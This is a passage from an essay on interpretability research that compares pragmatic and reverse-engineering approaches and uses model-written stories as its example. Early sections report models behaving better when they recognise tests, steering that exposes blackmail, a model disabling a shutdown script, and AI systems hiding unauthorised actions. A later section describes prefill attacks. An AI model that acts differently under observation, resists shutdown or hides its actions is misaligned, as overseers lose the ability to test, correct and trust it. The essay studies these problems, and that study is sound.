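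The post's main example, which Nanda also used in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour, or behaviour the developers don't intend. The rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it deliberately chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. The North Star is to stop models from acting differently when tested. The proxy task is to suppress awareness of being tested in one model that plainly has it.

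Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic did this by steering. It took a single pair of contrasting prompts and used the difference between the activations they produced. In simplified form, the change is

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{real}})$$

where $h$ is the model's activation during the safety test, $h_{\text{test}}$ and $h_{\text{real}}$ are its activations on a prompt that suggests a test and one that suggests real use, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With the difference subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved roughly 8% of the time. The researchers had a very incomplete idea of what was happening inside the model, and sparse autoencoders, despite all the work that had gone into them, did no better than the pair of prompts.

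The 8% figure could be misleading, because the direction might contain some concept related to misbehaviour, and subtracting it would then cause the misbehaviour that it seemed to uncover. The DeepMind team doesn't believe this happened, but calls it an important possibility to check. The obvious measure of success, whether the model stopped mentioning that it was in a test, was also too weak. Several steering directions had this effect without making the model blackmail anyone, so the silence alone did not show what had changed. The researchers also couldn't just look for the direction that produced the most blackmail, because they would then have been creating the result they were supposed to measure.

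The example also fits the recommended procedure less well than it first seems to. Google DeepMind reports that the work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and it turned out to blackmail more. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check, but not particularly helpful along the way. The DeepMind team attributes his group's success to unusually good research taste and early access to new models, advantages it doubts most readers have. It advises readers to explore for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, then look for a task that would confirm what they think they have learned, and move on if they can't find one.

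### Trying the easy methods first

The team also recommends "method minimalism", which means trying the simplest tools first, such as changing the prompt or reading the chain of thought, and building something complicated only when they fail. It used this approach to study why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model had a list of maths problems to solve, and it learned from a message that asking for the next one would lead to a shutdown before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being asked to allow the shutdown.

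This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the chain of thought, without ever examining Gemini's activations, and found that the model had two incompatible instructions and sometimes put the maths first. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied. Later, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. The DeepMind researchers guess that models with a lot of training in coding treat the script as a puzzle, but they can't really investigate without access to those models' internals. Confusion over the instructions is a convincing explanation for Gemini's behaviour, but it evidently doesn't cover every model.

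Google DeepMind says that this work is no longer mechanistic interpretability, and that the question doesn't matter much. The team used to do work that both used model internals and aimed at understanding, but now it also does work that meets only one of those conditions. The shutdown study sought understanding without using internals, while the steering of Sonnet 4.5 used internals mainly for control. Of the four meanings of "mechanistic" that Saphra and Wiegreffe found, only the social ones are broad enough to cover such work.

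A proxy task can still test understanding. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with its base model and found that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model reconsiders. If the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could continue fairly well. They guessed that it could already backtrack but was bad at determining when to do so. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. By the same standard, Wang and colleagues would deserve some credit for the prediction they drew from the name circuit, although the DeepMind team thinks models as small as GPT-2 small are too likely to have quirks of their own.

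### Anthropic's statement a year later

Anthropic, which Olah co-founded, had been the main centre of the older programme. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes the team's former aim as "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year the team has moved towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

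One reason for this view is that AI systems, including Claude, have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. People need to find out why, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey also worries that people will become less able to catch problems by reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

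The two statements therefore differ in tone, though they point in a similar direction. In 2025, DeepMind's researchers were pleasantly surprised by how much a chain of thought could teach them, and they treated looking inside the model as something to try when easier methods had failed. Lindsey expects the easier methods to fail more often. Both could be right, since method minimalism permits harder tools once the easier ones stop working.

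Both teams still do basic research. Anthropic continues to study how models think and generalise, and Lindsey says it has taken up new directions that describe model cognition "at different levels of abstraction". The J++ lens, from Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, seems to be an example. It uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Applied to the teacher story, it might show that the model represented retirement before the word appeared, without showing which heads and neurons produced the concept. DeepMind's team still uses its tools and says it would be delighted if reverse engineering led to a complex method that verifiably worked.

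The DeepMind team says that near-complete reverse engineering still looks far out of reach and isn't necessary, but that it "can't rule out" success with more time and investment. Lindsey opens with reasons based on urgency, which would hold even if full understanding were certain to arrive in twenty years. Both teams are therefore judging where to spend the next few years, which doesn't undermine the case for complete reverse engineering as a long-term goal. The DeepMind team's advice was about what one more researcher should do, and it assumed that too few people were doing practical work, though the team admitted that it found it hard to tell whether reverse engineering was overcrowded. That assumption is weaker now that Anthropic's team also does mostly practical work.

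### Shallow methods and late discoveries

Critics of the pragmatic view worry about what it selects for. The Effective Altruism Forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that work on internals takes extra resources and then has to compete with methods that don't need them, so what survives is "whatever cleared that bar, not whatever produced understanding". The post's example is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed at Anthropic and described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward descriptions that are readable or true.

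The critic objects that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which part of the description, and that the first copy can make things up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can answer that the method works where they tested it. AI agents equipped with it investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than the baselines did, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. The lack of access matters because the DeepMind team had criticised an earlier, similar contest in which researchers had the data and some solutions amounted to an elaborate search through it. Still, an investigator can reach the right verdict using a partly invented description. The Anthropic researchers sensibly checked their case studies with independent methods, and each important claim needs the same kind of check.

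In the comments on the Google DeepMind post, AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for their use. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had the theory, and considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. Rohin Shah, whom the team thanks for being right about many of its points first, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. He thinks these steps can substantially reduce the risks from AI without a fundamental understanding of intelligence.

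The team says the objection "might be true" and that its members disagree about how much weight to give it. They want some researchers to follow their curiosity, but they expect that too many already do, because researchers like that kind of work. Under the two-week limits, they say, a researcher with a good idea can check in and carry on. Newton's case doesn't show how many curious researchers spent a career on something that led nowhere, so it can't show what share of researchers should follow their curiosity.

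Gao's warning about methods that work for unknown reasons applies to the steering of Sonnet 4.5, since researchers could only partly explain why that direction worked. A commenter on the DeepMind post made a related point about prefill attacks, in which a researcher starts the model's answer with words like "My secret plan is" and lets it continue. The commenter said that these attacks work well now but that smarter models will probably detect them. The commenter wanted to try such methods on models trained to expect them, while one of the post's authors preferred to use a real model whenever it offers a good proxy.

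Pragmatists answer the broader worry by arguing that the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble current models, so a method tested on the newest model has a reasonable chance of working on the next. They add that much of what interpretability researchers find doesn't carry over to new models anyway, and the differences He and colleagues found between training runs support this point. Repeated testing seems the safer guide over one or two generations of models, but Gao's argument grows stronger over a longer period.

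### Could a question about stories qualify?

Neither team prioritizes storytelling, but the DeepMind researchers say they would take roughly the same approach if they had other goals. They also say that a test of understanding can count even if it has no obvious connection to safety, as long as the thing to be understood has one. Building a better tool for novelists would not qualify, and they call that kind of work applied interpretability because the real task is the goal, not a proxy for something else.

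In the post's footnote on the Sonnet 4.5 case, Google DeepMind asks whether the model's awareness of being tested might really be awareness that the scenario is fictional. A safety test that gives a model the chance to blackmail someone does have characters and a plot. Researchers could use Liu and colleagues' paired prompts to find a direction for storytelling, then subtract it during a safety test to see whether the model misbehaves more, with the same checks for side effects. This looks like a legitimate proxy task, because the result would affect how far anyone should trust such tests. But it would concern how a model tells fiction from fact, and would reveal little about how it builds a plot.

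The model that always writes happy endings is a harder case. To find out whether later training caused the habit, a method minimalist would start by giving the same story openings to a copy of the model saved before that training. If that copy also ends its stories happily, the later training can't be the whole cause. This test takes an afternoon and doesn't require examining activations. If the developer kept the earlier copy, it is therefore fairly easy to separate the effects of children's books and later training, even though the two causes seemed indistinguishable from the outside. Studying the model's internals would become useful if both causes had contributed, or if the habit survived every change to the prompt.

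Researchers could also borrow the design of the "Wait" experiment. A base model might be able to write a good quarrel or reconciliation when someone supplies the first few words, but rarely start one at the right point. A second model, trained to write stories, could then decide when the plot should turn while the base model did the rest of the writing. If readers liked the hybrid's stories nearly as much as those the second model wrote alone, that would be evidence that the training had mainly taught timing. This experiment does not require a complete circuit, and its prediction could easily fail, which is what the DeepMind team asks of a task about understanding. The team would also want a reason to care about the answer, and its list of reasons does not include people's use of these models to write stories.

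Even a successful experiment of this sort would leave much of the story unexplained. If the team's picture of networks is right, the structure that researchers can understand might account for the teacher's presence, the genre and perhaps the timing of the quarrel. Why the story has this particular quarrel, and why retirement resolves it, could depend on the long tail of messy rules that the team is content to ignore.

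## Describing the behaviour before looking for its parts

Top-down analysis would begin with the quarrel and the retirement. The researcher first describes what a model does when it tells a story, such as how an early event limits what can happen later, and only then looks for the heads and neurons responsible. Benzon argued for this order in December 2023, in a comment on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue in which Greenblatt had described the field as "working upward" from low-level components. Benzon agreed that identifying the components was essential, but he didn't think it was enough, because he couldn't see how anyone would work upward from them.

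He gave two illustrations. The first is that even a perfect catalogue of a Gothic cathedral's stone blocks, wooden beams, hinges, roof tiles and coloured glass would not show that the building needs flying buttresses. The second, from Steven Pinker's *How the Mind Works*, is about a customer in an antique shop who can't make sense of an odd metal contraption until the shopkeeper explains that it's an olive pitter.

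The cathedral comparison is a little unfair to circuit researchers, because it starts with a pile of stones, while they have the complete model and can remove any part to see what fails. The olive pitter is a better comparison, because a customer can hold the whole device and work its handles but may still never realise that it is for pitting olives.

### Princess Aurora and William the Lazy

Benzon studied how ChatGPT handled stories by having it retell them with one character changed. He adapted the method from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who showed in *Mythologiques* how each of hundreds of myths could come from another by a systematic change. Benzon could ask for a particular change and see what else changed with it, while Lévi-Strauss could only compare myths that people had already told.

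Benzon described the first results in January 2023 on his blog, New Savanna, in *The structuralist aesthetics of ChatGPT* (2023). He started with a story ChatGPT had written, in which a dragon terrorises a kingdom and none of the knights can defeat it. Princess Aurora, who has a beautiful voice, travels to its lair and calms it by singing. Benzon pasted the story into the prompt and asked for the same story about Prince Henry the Eloquent, with any other changes that seemed necessary. Very little changed. Henry has short, dark hair and calms the dragon by talking to it, and the paragraph in which the dragon arrives is the same word for word.

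Prince William the Lazy had a much larger effect. He is reluctant to leave his comfortable castle, so he looks for a plan that takes little effort. He gives the knights a potion that protects them from the dragon's flames, and they kill it while he offers guidance from home. The story ends with the moral that a little laziness can have its advantages. Benzon assumed that ChatGPT added the potion so that William could stay lazy and still save the kingdom. The knights also needed a new advantage because they had already failed once.

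Benzon then used William's story as the source and asked for a version about Princess Aurora the Swift. The potion disappeared from the story, and she killed the dragon herself with a sword. She still summoned the knights, but they only cheered. The same thing happened with Aurora the Terrible. Benzon asked whether the knights were left over from the source or whether the story required someone to praise the heroine. He said he couldn't tell from one example, which was why Lévi-Strauss had needed so many.

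He also tried a hero called XP-708-DQ. In *ChatGPT tells stories about XP-708-DQ*, Benzon reports that ChatGPT made the character a robot without being told to, as he had expected, but also unexpectedly replaced the dragon with a witch. In the version from his March working paper, *ChatGPT tells stories, and a note about reverse engineering* (2023), the kingdom became a galaxy and the dragon became aliens in spaceships. When the hero was a giant chocolate milkshake, the threat was a volcano whose heat melted everything.

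### Story, segment and sentence

The working paper contains twelve such experiments. From them, Benzon conjectured that the probabilities from which ChatGPT draws its next token are nested on three levels: the whole story, the segments within it and the sentences within each segment. Once a story begins, its overall range of possibilities is fixed. Each segment has a narrower range within that, and each sentence has a narrower one still. Benzon put this in words, but a rough formula would be

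$$P(w \mid t) = \sum_{k} \sum_{g} P(k \mid t)\, P(g \mid k, t)\, P(w \mid g, k, t)$$

where $w$ is the next token, $t$ is the text so far, $k$ is the kind of story and $g$ is the current segment. The formula alone says almost nothing, since probability theory allows this kind of split for any labels one likes. The conjecture adds that $k$ settles early and then stays put, that $g$ changes only when one segment gives way to the next, and that the model's weights encode this arrangement. Those claims could be wrong, which makes them worth testing.

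In *The idea that ChatGPT is simply predicting the next word*, Benzon identifies five story segments, which fit Aurora's story well: the initial situation, a disturbance, a plan, its execution and a celebration. He thinks the whole sequence is in place when ChatGPT starts to write. A commenter replied that if a person wrote the first half of such a story, ChatGPT would presumably finish it in the same form, although it could not have planned the half it didn't write. On this view, the five segments are just the usual form of such stories.

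Benzon's experiments can't settle this because he had no access to the model's activations. He also chose the cases himself and used only ChatGPT. He claims that the story changes more when the new character differs more from the old one, but he did not measure how different two characters or two stories were. The two robot stories, one with a witch and one with aliens, show how much can vary between attempts. His instructions invited ChatGPT to make further changes, so it is not very surprising that it made some. The original story was also in the prompt, so simple copying could explain much of what stayed the same. Benzon himself expected that induction heads, which complete repeated names and phrases, were involved.

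Some attempts failed outright. When Benzon replaced the dragon in the source story with a rogue robot, ChatGPT left out the robot and returned to the old plot. On another try, it produced a dark sorceress. It included the robot only after he mentioned the robot in the instruction above the story. He suspected that ChatGPT had lost track of which character should be the villain, but he couldn't rule out a problem with how the chat session stored earlier text.

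Many of these weaknesses are easy to fix. A researcher could ask for a hundred retellings for each hero, include a control in which one singing princess replaces another, and count the changes in each segment. Benzon later collected twenty stories from the one-word prompt "story" for *ChatGPT tells 20 versions of its prototypical story*. He treats the recurring pattern as a clue to the structure of the underlying model, but assumes that the training that turned the model into a chatbot also affected the stories.

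Claude wrote a more recent version of the argument on his blog, *Why Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Phenomenology* (2026), after Benzon uploaded some of his observations in January 2026 and asked the model how they related to mechanistic interpretability. Claude's text also has three levels, but they are individual story elements, sequences of events and abstract patterns such as the hero's journey. It also describes the prince as fighting with a sword, although Henry only talks. It is therefore a poor guide to what Benzon found in 2023, but it explains one of his points well: circuit researchers can learn what to look for from studies of behaviour, and their results can show how the model produces that behaviour.

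### Marr's three levels

Benzon said he was thinking of David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. In a passage that appears in the University of Basel's *Blueprints of the Mind*, Marr compares studying the brain to studying a bird. Feathers and wings make sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics, and Marr thought nobody could understand why neurons in the visual system behave as they do just by studying their anatomy and physiology. He proposed three levels of explanation, which he called computational, algorithmic and implementation.

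The story of William the Lazy illustrates the three levels. The computational level describes what the system computes and why. Here, ChatGPT takes a story and a new hero, and returns a story in which that hero overcomes the threat in a way that suits him. The algorithmic level describes the procedure. ChatGPT might settle the hero, the threat and the method before writing the story. Or it might copy the old story sentence by sentence and depart from it only when something clashes, as "she set out to find the dragon" clashes with laziness. Either procedure could produce the potion in William's story. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

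Benzon's conjecture is closer to the form explanation. The knights who follow Aurora the Swift only to cheer are weak evidence for copying. A procedure that patches an old story would tend to leave such characters behind, but a form could also include a role for admirers.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, argue that cognitive scientists already have methods for this kind of problem because they have spent decades studying minds they could not look inside. With language models they also have an advantage at the computational level, because people chose the training objective, which is to predict the next token. This objective suggests that a model should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where how common it is should not matter. McCoy and colleagues had already confirmed this prediction. When GPT-4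 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if it was 29, a number people write less often.

Top-down analysis let the researchers predict a strange failure without looking at any neurons. By the same reasoning, a model trained only to predict text should have less trouble writing a story in which the hero wins than one in which the dragon wins and everyone carries on as before. Later training as a chatbot could strengthen or weaken that tendency, so any test would need to include the model from before that training.

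At the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues use errors and similarity judgements to infer how a system represents things. Like people, GPT-3 rated musical tones as less alike the further apart they were, except that it rated tones an octave apart as more alike. A researcher could use leftover details, such as the cheering knights, to investigate how a model retells stories. Ku and colleagues place circuits and sparse autoencoders at the implementation level, although they accept that the distinction between the two levels is less clear in neural networks.

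Angelou (2025) puts more emphasis on this blurring in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calling the framework a "leaky abstraction", a programmers' term for a simplification that doesn't fully hide the details beneath it. Angelou argues that researchers choose where one level ends and the next begins, and have to justify that choice. The fuller version of the paper puts circuits at the algorithmic level and reserves the implementation level for hardware such as processors and memory, so it differs from Ku and colleagues on where most of the field's work belongs.

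The name circuit shows why both choices are reasonable, because the paper describes both a procedure, "copy the name that hasn't been repeated", and the 26 heads that carry it out. Angelou also mentions rounding errors, which belong to the hardware. If "retired" and "resigned" were almost equally likely, a tiny error could determine which word the model produces and so change the rest of the story. Showing formally how facts at one level follow from facts at another is a separate problem that Marr's framework doesn't solve. Angelou still considers the framework the most useful tool available for sorting explanations.

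Kelly (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, argues that current discussion of language models has neglected the algorithmic level. The training objective describes the pressure that produced a system, not the system itself. Benzon's nested levels are an attempt to fill this gap for stories. They may be wrong, but a detailed list of neurons would not fill the gap either.

### The argument from complex systems

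In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a broader case for starting with high-level behaviour. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule in the air, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up each neuron's contribution. Hendrycks and Hiscott think language models are complex systems of the same kind, with properties that appear only when huge numbers of parts interact.

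They also point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can use has to be very short. They suspect that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far simpler model would have been enough. A short explanation also leaves out the unusual cases, where many of the risks arise. They add that some models behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers, so studying single components may be less informative than studying how the components work together.

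Instead, they favour representation engineering, which treats patterns across many neurons as the basic unit. Researchers find a pattern for a property such as honesty and then use it to steer the model, much as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This involves looking inside the model, so it is less purely top-down than Benzon's experiments. But researchers still have to name the property before looking for its pattern. For stories, that means deciding whether to search for suspense, a character's motive, or something that literary critics have no word for.

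The comparison with weather has limits. Temperature and pressure can summarise billions of gas molecules because molecules of the same gas are interchangeable, but neurons aren't if Cammarata is right that most have a describable function of their own. Meteorologists also know which quantities to measure and have equations for how they change, whereas nobody has an equivalent set of quantities for plots. The point about unusual cases also applies to high-level explanations, because a pattern for "story" would leave out most of what distinguishes William's story from Aurora's.

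The AI Frontiers essay's claim that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" looks too harsh after the practical results of the past year and a half, but one of its examples is still directly relevant to stories. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of the company's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that seemed to handle a particular task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those parts did worse. The essay takes this to mean that the explanation was only partial, and stories vary far more than the format of a test.

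### Starting from what anyone can see

In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) rely on behaviour more than Benzon does. They begin with ordinary observations, for example that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. Correct answers, they argue, are normally evidence of knowledge, knowledge implies belief, and actions are evidence of intentions and goals. They conclude that such models are full linguistic and cognitive agents, but stress that this conclusion rests on evidence and could be wrong, just as someone found with a knife beside a body might not be the murderer.

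Cappelen and Dever would presumably say that ChatGPT gave William's knights a potion because it knew they had already lost. Benzon, who had seen the same kind of behaviour, thought that models probably don't think, though he also believed that the ordinary concept of thought no longer worked well for them. Neither view explains how the earlier defeat affected the choice of "potion". Cappelen and Dever can leave that question open because they mainly want to establish whether the model has a mind, but an explanation of storytelling has to answer it.

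Their criticism of mechanistic interpretability is more useful here. They argue that finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for showing that a system thinks in a certain way. To show that it isn't necessary, they imagine a speaker whose brain contains the full rules of grammar but normally relies on quick shortcuts, which the rules occasionally correct. Someone who recorded the brain during a conversation would see only the shortcuts, yet the speaker would still be following the rules. The rules could even be outside the speaker's head, in the habits of a community.

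Similarly, training on millions of stories might leave a model with thousands of small tendencies that together produce a beginning, a middle and an end, without anything inside it representing the five segments. Benzon's description would then fit the texts but not the weights. Cappelen and Dever would probably not object, but a researcher who wanted to change the third segment would have no single direction to adjust.

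Cappelen and Dever's argument about sufficiency concerns labels. Suppose researchers find the image that most excites a neuron and say it shows a dog's snout. The pixels alone don't determine what they represent, so the researchers need some further reason to think that the network uses them to represent snouts. The same applies to a feature labelled "personal growth". Researchers can change the feature and observe how the story changes. This partly answers the objection because it can show what the feature does, but the researchers still choose the words that describe the result. Cappelen and Dever don't think this makes the research useless.

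### Circuit researchers already start from a task

A simple reply to Benzon is that circuit researchers usually know what they are looking for. According to Angelou, they form a hypothesis about what part of a network does before they ablate it. Wang and colleagues, for example, knew what the mechanism was for and had a procedure for the name task before they looked for the heads.

This answers Benzon for most circuit research. It is a weaker defence of complete reverse engineering, because nobody can choose a task in advance for every neuron in Gemma 3. It also leaves open what the task should be when the behaviour is telling a story, and Benzon can't yet supply the description he asks for. Aristotle said that a proper story has a beginning, a middle and an end. Benzon notes that scholars have been trying for decades to establish what makes each of these proper, and he doesn't expect them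 to succeed soon. In October 2023 he also wrote that story grammars, as traditionally understood, were not a reasonable way to think about stories.

A theory of human stories might not fit a language model. Benzon assumes some resemblance between the two, because he would otherwise have no tools for thinking about the model. Resnik, in *Are language models models?*, is sceptical of treating language models as models of human cognition and finds problems at all three of Marr's levels. Liu and colleagues avoid some of the difficulty by taking categories from narrative theory and checking whether the model's activations differ between them.

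Researchers could also make progress without a complete theory, because some of Benzon's observations are small enough to turn into tasks. For example, two story openings could differ in one sentence, which says either that the knights fought the dragon and lost or that they were away when it came. Both would continue: "William stayed in his castle and sent for the knights. He gave them a". If the model keeps track of the defeat, "potion" should be more likely relative to "map" in the first version than in the second. Researchers could measure this difference, as they do the gap between "Mary" and "John", and swap activations between the two versions to find out which parts of the model carry information about the defeat to the end of the passage.

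If this worked, it would explain why the knights get help, though not why ChatGPT sent them. Studying many such tasks would gradually explain more of the story, but without a list of everything a storyteller has to do, nobody would know how much was left to explain. Researchers would also tend to study the parts of storytelling they could reduce to a choice between two words.

Sparse autoencoders partly get around this, because they collect features without anyone choosing a task first. They might reveal a distinction that the model uses and no critic has thought of. Someone would still have to work out what the distinction was for, and could reasonably get it wrong, just as the customer in Pinker's shop could squeeze the handles, watch a small pin pass through a small ring, and conclude that the tool was made for cherries.

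## What makes an account of internals an explanation

The customer in the antique shop could have asked the shopkeeper what the tool was for. With a language model there is nobody to ask, because its mechanism came from training and no designer ever knew how it worked. Suppose one researcher says that ChatGPT fits its stories to a five-segment form, and another says that it copies an old story and patches it. They can settle the disagreement only by examining the model, and only if there is a right answer to find. Supporters of complete reverse engineering assume that there is, but pragmatists don't need to, since two equally useful accounts serve their purposes equally well.

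### Changing one thing at a time

A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, what each part does, and how their arrangement produces the behaviour. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner contrast this with merely describing the behaviour again in other words, a mistake they call the re-description fallacy. Saying that a model wrote about the teacher's retirement by predicting tokens and multiplying matrices doesn't explain why it wrote about that, because the same is true of every other sentence it has written.

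Researchers look for the parts of a model that matter by testing for direct causes. One thing directly causes another if some change to the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed. A successful probe doesn't establish this. Millière and Buckner imagine someone throwing block letters into a pond. A sensitive enough device might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with the word. Similarly, a probe that detects "retirement" in a model's activations may be picking up information the model doesn't use.

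The usual experiment is activation patching, and Wang and colleagues used a form of it on the name task. A researcher saves the model's activations on "The capital of France is", then runs the model on "The capital of Germany is" with one component's activation replaced with the saved one. If the answer shifts from "Berlin" to "Paris", that component carries information that the model uses.

Millière and Buckner also describe a 2021 experiment that is closer to storytelling, because the model had to keep track of a changing situation. Li, Nye and Andreas studied models trained on instructions for handling coloured liquids in beakers. One passage described emptying the first beaker, and another described emptying the second. The researchers combined activations from the two to represent both beakers as empty, a situation that appeared in neither passage. The instructions the model generated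 next were consistent with two empty beakers more often than before, though not always. The same method failed on a similar network with random weights, so the effect probably came from something the model had learned.

### Four conditions and a conjecture

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes four conditions an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic interpretability.

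An explanation must be model-level, meaning that it covers only the network and not the software that picks each token and may call other tools. This condition is awkward for stories because the network never produces a whole story by itself, and the random choice of a word such as "retired" happens outside it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this as a limit of the field. In practice, researchers can record every choice and explain each step given the text so far, but they then have to join several hundred explanations together.

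An explanation must also be ontic, meaning that it refers to things that exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of explaining that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This explanation goes step by step, but it fails because the aether doesn't exist. Benzon's five segments would pass this test only if something in the model corresponded to them.

Third, an explanation must be causal-mechanistic, with an unbroken chain from cause to effect. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" mentions something real but skips all the steps from the material to the weight. Explanations that cite correlations, general laws or purposes fail for the same reason. "ChatGPT added the potion so that William could stay lazy" makes sense as a comment on the story, but it leaves out how the laziness led to the potion.

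Finally, the explanation must be falsifiable, meaning that an experiment could show it to be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say least about this condition, though it rules out a lot. For example, it rules out the claim that a feature has something to do with personal growth, because almost any result would fit it. A falsifiable claim would be that removing the feature stops the teacher from learning from her mistakes, which would be wrong if she still learned from them after the feature was removed.

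An explanation can meet all four conditions and still be false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An account is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's, layer by layer. They think each trained network has a single ideal explanation for researchers to aim at, stated in terms of the structures the network has learned. A complete printout of the network's arithmetic would prove that the input leads to the output, but it would not be a good explanation because nobody would learn much from it.

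The case for a single ideal explanation adapts a well-known argument about science. If physics were badly wrong, it would be a miracle that its predictions came true so often. Similarly, if an account correctly predicts a network's activations at every layer, it is probably close to the truth. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't show that only one account can be right, because two different accounts might predict the activations equally well.

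Ayonrinde and Jaburi also propose the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence of the relevant kind, and its weak form that they can understand most of it. A model may, however, depend on "alien concepts", which people could not understand with any amount of effort or translation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the principle as a conjecture, without arguing for it, and say that the interpretability project is intractable if the principle is false.

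Whatever led the model to make the teacher retire may not be a concept that any reader has, even though readers understand stories well enough. Gao's hope of fully understanding networks requires something close to the strong principle. Pragmatists don't need a principle that strong, because they are willing to steer a model with a direction they only partly understand.

### Scoring a circuit

Researchers who have found a circuit usually begin by measuring its behavioural faithfulness. The standard formula, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use in *MIB*, is

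$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the full model. $C$ is the circuit, tested by neutralising every component outside it, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with every component neutralised. The function $m$ measures how strongly the behaviour shows up. In the name task, $m$ is the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John".

Suppose the full model scores 3.0, the circuit 2.6 and the empty circuit 0.2. The faithfulness is then (2.6 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2), or about 0.86, which means the circuit recovers about 86% of what the full model adds to the empty circuit's score. If the empty circuit had scored 2.0, the same circuit would have a faithfulness of only 0.6, because the empty circuit would account for most of its score. The share of loss explained, which Greenblatt and others used to judge explanations, is the same formula with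 the negative of the loss as $m$.

A circuit can also score above 1. If it leaves out some heads that normally work against the right name, it might reach 3.4, for a faithfulness of 1.14. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two different goals, so they split the measure in two. One version rewards circuits that do the task well. The other penalises departures from 1 in either direction, and is better for explaining what a model does. The distinction matters because Zhang and colleagues found that the name circuit usually gave the right name where GPT-2 small got it wrong.

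A circuit can have a faithfulness of exactly 1 and still be missing parts. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested for completeness, by removing the same parts from the circuit and from the full model and checking whether both scores changed by the same amount. If removing four heads cuts the circuit's score from 2.6 to 0.5 but the model's only from 3.0 to 2.8, something outside the circuit must be compensating for the loss. A version of the name circuit without its backup heads would fail in this way.

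A circuit that includes the whole model is automatically faithful and complete, so researchers also want circuits to be minimal. Every part of a minimal circuit makes a difference, at least once certain other parts are removed. This qualification allows for backup heads, which seem to do nothing until the heads they replace stop working.

MIB, a benchmark for methods that find circuits, accounts for minimality by evaluating each method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. A good method reaches high faithfulness with few connections. The tasks are completing a sentence with the right name, simple arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Mueller and colleagues used four existing language models and also trained one to contain a known circuit for the name task, so in that one case they could check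 a method's circuit against the correct one.

Attribution methods and mask optimisation were best at finding circuits. Attribution methods estimate how much each connection matters without testing every one separately, and mask optimisation learns which connections the model can do without. A second track tested methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in a sum. Distributed alignment search, a supervised method that learns from examples where to look, did best, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. This result favours Cammarata's view, although the researchers had specified the variable in advance, which sparse autoencoders don't require.

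Mueller and colleagues take the clear differences between methods as a sign of real progress. That seems fair for tasks like these, which all have a checkable right answer.

### Why a story has no single score

Mueller and colleagues concede in a footnote that "no choice of $m$ is perfect", because the measure $m$ helps to define the task. This is a small problem for names, but it is hard to see what $m$ should be for stories.

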